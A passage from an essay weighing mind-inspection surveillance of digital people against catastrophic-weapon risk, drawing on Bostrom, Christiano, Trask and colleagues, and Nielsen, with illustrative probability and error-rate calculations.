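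Ćirković presents this as an addition to Bostrom's framework and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary. Before anyone resorts to it, he would try to win back people whom repression has radicalized, which he thinks might work because opposition to tyranny suggests an underlying moral sense. He would also map possible paths of technology to find the dangerous ones in advance. The map could let governments guard a few lines of research and leave most private thought alone. But it would also help a hidden designer decide where to look, and Bostrom notes that studying risks can itself create dangerous information.

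Digital minds might strengthen the effect. If an overseer mistreated a digital person who then escaped and made a million copies, the overseer would have a million enemies with the same grievance.

### Reading a mind and copying it

Anyone who can read a digital mind's complete state can also run the person. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a "copy problem": once people share information, nothing technical stops the recipient from misusing it, though laws and social penalties may deter them. If the information is a whole mind, the recipient also gains power over a person.

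Suppose a government overseer let digital people live in Christiano's secure homes as long as it kept a copy of each key. Because the controller in *Secure homes for digital people* decrypts and signs with the same key, the overseer could open a saved state, remove a memory or change a loyalty, sign the result, and return it to the controller as genuine. Using separate keys for reading and signing, and giving the overseer only the reading key, would prevent this forgery. But the overseer could still run the decrypted mind on another machine, where neither the controller nor the tamper-resistant counter would restrain the overseer.

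The overseer could then question one copy of a person after another, which secure homes are meant to prevent. A human prisoner who survives torture can testify, but the original person might never learn that the copies had existed. The threat of making more copies would coerce many people who had done nothing wrong.

Bostrom briefly considers rulers willing to kill a large part of their own population. Today they would risk revolt and economic collapse. An AI police force and robot workers might remove these risks, though he thinks the same technology would usually weaken a ruler's reasons for killing. A ruler of digital people could replace dissidents with copies of obedient workers, or edit the dissidents until they obeyed, so the threat of a labour shortage or rebellion would be a weak deterrent.

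A ban might add less to this danger than it seems to, because Christiano expects that most digital people will never have secure homes. In the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, a participant guesses that most will live in densely packed "cities" of hardware so that they can talk to one another quickly. This would probably leave them vulnerable to whoever runs the infrastructure, and protected more often by trust than by cryptography. A tyrant could then read most digital people whether or not encryption was legal. The ban would take secure homes away from the remaining few, who probably include those with the most reason to fear the government.

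### The overseer's own secrets

To be consistent, the ban would have to cover every computation that cannot be monitored and could design a weapon. The overseer's own computers would be among the first it covered, because recognizing a weapon design in somebody's thoughts requires extensive knowledge of weapons, and the computers would accumulate every design they found. The ban would allow these computers only if outsiders could inspect them, and those outsiders would then have access to the designs and to the private thoughts of everyone the overseer had examined.

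Trask and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem". Anyone appointed to watch how others use information becomes even better informed than they are, and must be watched too. The ban would also cover states' secret military and intelligence computing. Its supporters would have to support opening all of that to inspection or argue that governments deserve an exemption.

The usual argument for an exemption is that officials are few, vetted and accountable. They may also be less likely than a random stranger to want the end of civilization, since it would end their own power. But an official who did want it would have far better means, because a government already has the laboratories, supplies and trained staff that a private designer would need to find. If a private designer with a finished design had one chance in 10,000 of completing the later stages and a rogue government team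 had one chance in two, one such team would be as dangerous as 5,000 hidden designers. An overseer is also more than one person. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, American commanders several ranks below the president had authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Rival governments could inspect one another's machines, as they inspect some weapons under treaties. No government would be exempt, but this works only while several independent powers exist. A single dominant superpower, which Bostrom thinks could also stabilize the world, would have no rival to inspect it.

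### Built in calm or built in panic

Bostrom gives two answers to the charge that surveillance leads to totalitarianism. The first is that a careful surveillance project started before a crisis may prevent a reckless one later. If people would build a surveillance system anyway after the first attack, building it earlier and better might reduce the risk of tyranny.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a crisis will lead to a rushed system, and that a rushed system has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. If nobody builds anything in advance, the risk of tyranny from this source is 6 per cent. A careful system that removed the need for a rushed one would be an improvement only if its own risk of tyranny were below 6 per cent.

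Bostrom's answer assumes that the careful system's safeguards would survive the crisis. If frightened officials removed them, the same 20 per cent chance of a crisis and 30 per cent chance of tyranny would apply to the system they had inherited. The total would then be about 9 per cent, and waiting would have been safer. The answer works only if officials cannot remove the safeguards in an emergency, when they would most want to.

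His second answer is that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting for the ability to stop attacks that would devastate civilization. He mentions other benefits too, such as milder punishments and, if global governance became effective, fewer wars. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

### One risk against the other

Let x be the yearly probability of devastation that inspection removes, and y the yearly probability of permanent tyranny that it adds. Let C be the loss from the catastrophe and T the loss from the tyranny. Inspection is worthwhile, considering only these two dangers, if

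x × C > y × T.

The losses need a common unit, such as years of good life. Suppose that devastation kills 1.2 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years. C is then 48 billion life-years. Suppose that the tyranny rules eight billion people for a thousand years and makes each year of life a tenth less worth living. T is then 800 billion life-years, nearly 17 times as large. Both cases in the table use these losses, and all the figures are illustrative.

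| | A case for inspection | A case against |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of devastation removed (x) | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Yearly risk of tyranny added (y) | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Life-years saved per year, on average | 96 million | 4.8 million |
| Life-years lost per year, on average | 40 million | 400 million |

The first column might describe someone who expects hidden minds to soon design pathogens that are easy to make. Its value for y would roughly double Caplan's estimate of the yearly risk of world totalitarianism. The second column might describe someone who thinks that checks on laboratories would stop most plots anyway, and that the power to read minds would greatly tempt rulers. Neither person is obviously unreasonable, and no existing measurement shows which is right.

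The result in the first case is also easy to reverse. Suppose the dangerous period lasts twenty years, until good defences arrive, but the inspection apparatus is so hard to dismantle that it lasts a century. Inspection then saves about 1.9 billion life-years over the twenty years and loses about 4 billion over the century. To show a net gain, a supporter of inspection needs a credible way to end it.

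C and T matter as much as the probabilities. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilization could recover, so C may be a recoverable loss while T may be permanent, which favours the critic. The comparison changes if the weapon would cause human extinction. Bostrom counts both extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, and someone who thought the two equally bad could ignore C and T and compare x with y directly. That comparison would favour inspection by forty to one in the first case and count against it by five to one in the second. If the regime could make copies of people to torture them, a year of life under it might be worse than no life at all, and T could exceed even the loss from extinction.

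### Revealing one fact only

Both sides could accept some oversight if an inspector could learn that a mind was not designing a weapon and learn nothing else. Bostrom calls this "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but says further study is needed on whether anybody would achieve it in practice.

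Trask and colleagues turn the idea into a general theory. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets officials count votes without learning how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what is in it. A barman who checks a driver's licence only needs to know that the customer is old enough, but he also sees everything else on the card, which Trask and colleagues call the "bundling problem". They divide structured transparency into five components and illustrate them with a letter.

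| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work out more than the sender intended | Leaving sensitive details out of the text |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature |
| Output verification | Nobody has tampered with the process | The wax seal |
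| Flow governance | Only the agreed parties can change how the information is used | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows |

They do not discuss minds, but an inspection of a digital person could combine the five components as follows.

1. Several independent bodies each hold one share of the mind's key. They might be a court, a foreign government, a human rights organization and an association of digital people. None of them can open the mind alone.
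2. They agree on an inspection program and publish its code, so that anybody can check what it looks for.
3. The machine that runs the mind supplies its encrypted state, with a signature showing that this is the state now running and not a harmless substitute.
4. The holders run the program together on the encrypted state. None of them sees the mind or any intermediate result.
5. The program reports "clear" or "flagged", with evidence that it ran correctly, and reveals nothing else.

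A technique called secure multi-party computation makes the fourth step possible. Suppose three holders want to add 12 and 5 without any of them learning either number. Somebody splits 12 into shares of 40, 7 and −35, and 5 into shares of −9, 30 and −16, and gives each holder one share of each number. Each holder adds their two shares, which gives 31, 37 and −51. These results add up to 17, although each holder's shares looked like random numbers. The same approach can in theory perform any computation. Trask and colleagues note that it needs less computing than homomorphic encryption but many more messages between the parties. Nobody has tried it on anything like a whole mind.

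Requiring more holders to agree lowers the risk of abuse but makes it more likely that an inspection is blocked. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10 per cent chance of corruption in a given decade. If all five must agree, the chance that every one is corrupt is one in 100,000. But if each honest holder has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or being unavailable, an inspection goes ahead only 59 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, an inspection goes ahead 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that three or more are corrupt rises to nearly 1 per cent. These figures are based on the holders being independent, and a movement that captured a world government might capture all of them together.

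A corrupt majority could combine their shares, recover the key and copy the mind. One remedy would be to give the digital person a share that every inspection requires. The person could then refuse an inspection, and the authorities could respond by pausing them, a far smaller power than reading them. In effect, this would replace a ban on encrypted minds with a ban on minds that refuse a narrow inspection.

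Even honest answers can reveal too much if the inspectors ask enough questions. Twenty answers of "clear" or "flagged" can distinguish about a million possibilities. A government could also replace the program that looks for pathogens with one that looks for disloyalty, using the same machinery. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic" and that whoever designs an arrangement may not share the ideals of the people subject to it. The rules for changing the program and limiting the questions therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

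A plotter could also encrypt the work a second time inside the home and keep the only key outside. The program would find only random-looking strings, so it would have to flag those too, including many that hold innocent secrets. Access to a mind's state also does not guarantee understanding it.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could enhance liberty. He thinks we should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's solution and suspects there are other ways out, but he doesn't want to dismiss it reflexively. He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm to individuals. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen. He does not hold these organizations up as models, but he wants to know why they have done less damage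 and whether good design could prevent the harm they still do.

He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance". He would consider the system beneficial if it preserved freedom of action, many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology, and could detect and suppress catastrophic risks. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they are appropriate and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since mathematics cannot prove things about the real world.

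Nielsen offers the idea as an alternative to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built the most powerful systems. Surveillance could also catch bad actors, and he considers it more naturally preventive and more naturally a monopoly than computation.

Nielsen has not designed such a system, but he identifies three faults in most existing ones that people could try to correct. Outsiders have little say in how the systems are designed or run, so the first step would be real external oversight. The agencies seldom divide work among people with different motives, so the second would be to start doing so. They also often face no effective competition. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it suggests that designers have neglected some obvious improvements. He mentions Signal, the encrypted messaging app, as an example of what happens when the authority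 in charge genuinely tries to put users first.

The third improvement conflicts with his observation that surveillance tends towards monopoly. The two could be reconciled if a single system inspected minds while several rival teams wrote its programs, searched for its mistakes and reported abuses. The comparison of Apple with the Stasi is also less useful than it seems. Apple's customers can buy another phone, and the company operates in countries with courts and a free press. A world overseer with a key to every mind might face none of these limits, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on the safeguards inside the system.

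### A thousand innocents for every plotter

An honest overseer with a narrow program would still make mistakes. Suppose there are ten billion digital minds and one in a million is a plotter. The program catches all 10,000 plotters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent minds, which is about ten million, or a thousand for every plotter. A flagged mind is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the program is right about 99.9 per cent of the minds it examines.

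Bostrom expected a frightened public to accept a hundred innocents per plotter. To meet even that ratio, the program could wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of innocent minds, or one million people. The ratio of innocents to plotters is roughly the error rate divided by the proportion of plotters, so it gets worse as plotters become rarer.

| Plotters in the population | Innocents per plotter at a 0.1% error rate | At 0.01% | At 0.0001% |
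|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are for a single inspection. A plot may begin at any time, so the overseer would have to keep checking. If each daily check wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocent minds at random, it would flag about 3.6 per cent of them, or roughly 360 million, at least once in a year. To keep the yearly total to one million, the overseer could wrongly flag only one innocent mind in 3.65 million each day.

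A second, independent test that cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first would cut the number of innocents flagged per plotter from a thousand to ten. But the two tests would probably make the same mistakes, since a vaccine researcher whose thoughts resembled a plotter's might fail both. A more careful test might also have to reveal more about the person, which would undo some of the benefit of structured transparency.

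The harm done by an error depends on what happens to the people the program flags. If a million innocent people are each paused for a day while somebody checks them, they lose about 2,700 years in total. That is a serious harm, but far smaller than the harm of imprisoning them or letting officials read their minds. Harsher treatment would also give some of them a reason to hate the overseer. If the program flagged ten million innocent people and one in a thousand became a destroyer as a result, inspection would create 10,000 new destroyers, as many as there were at the start.
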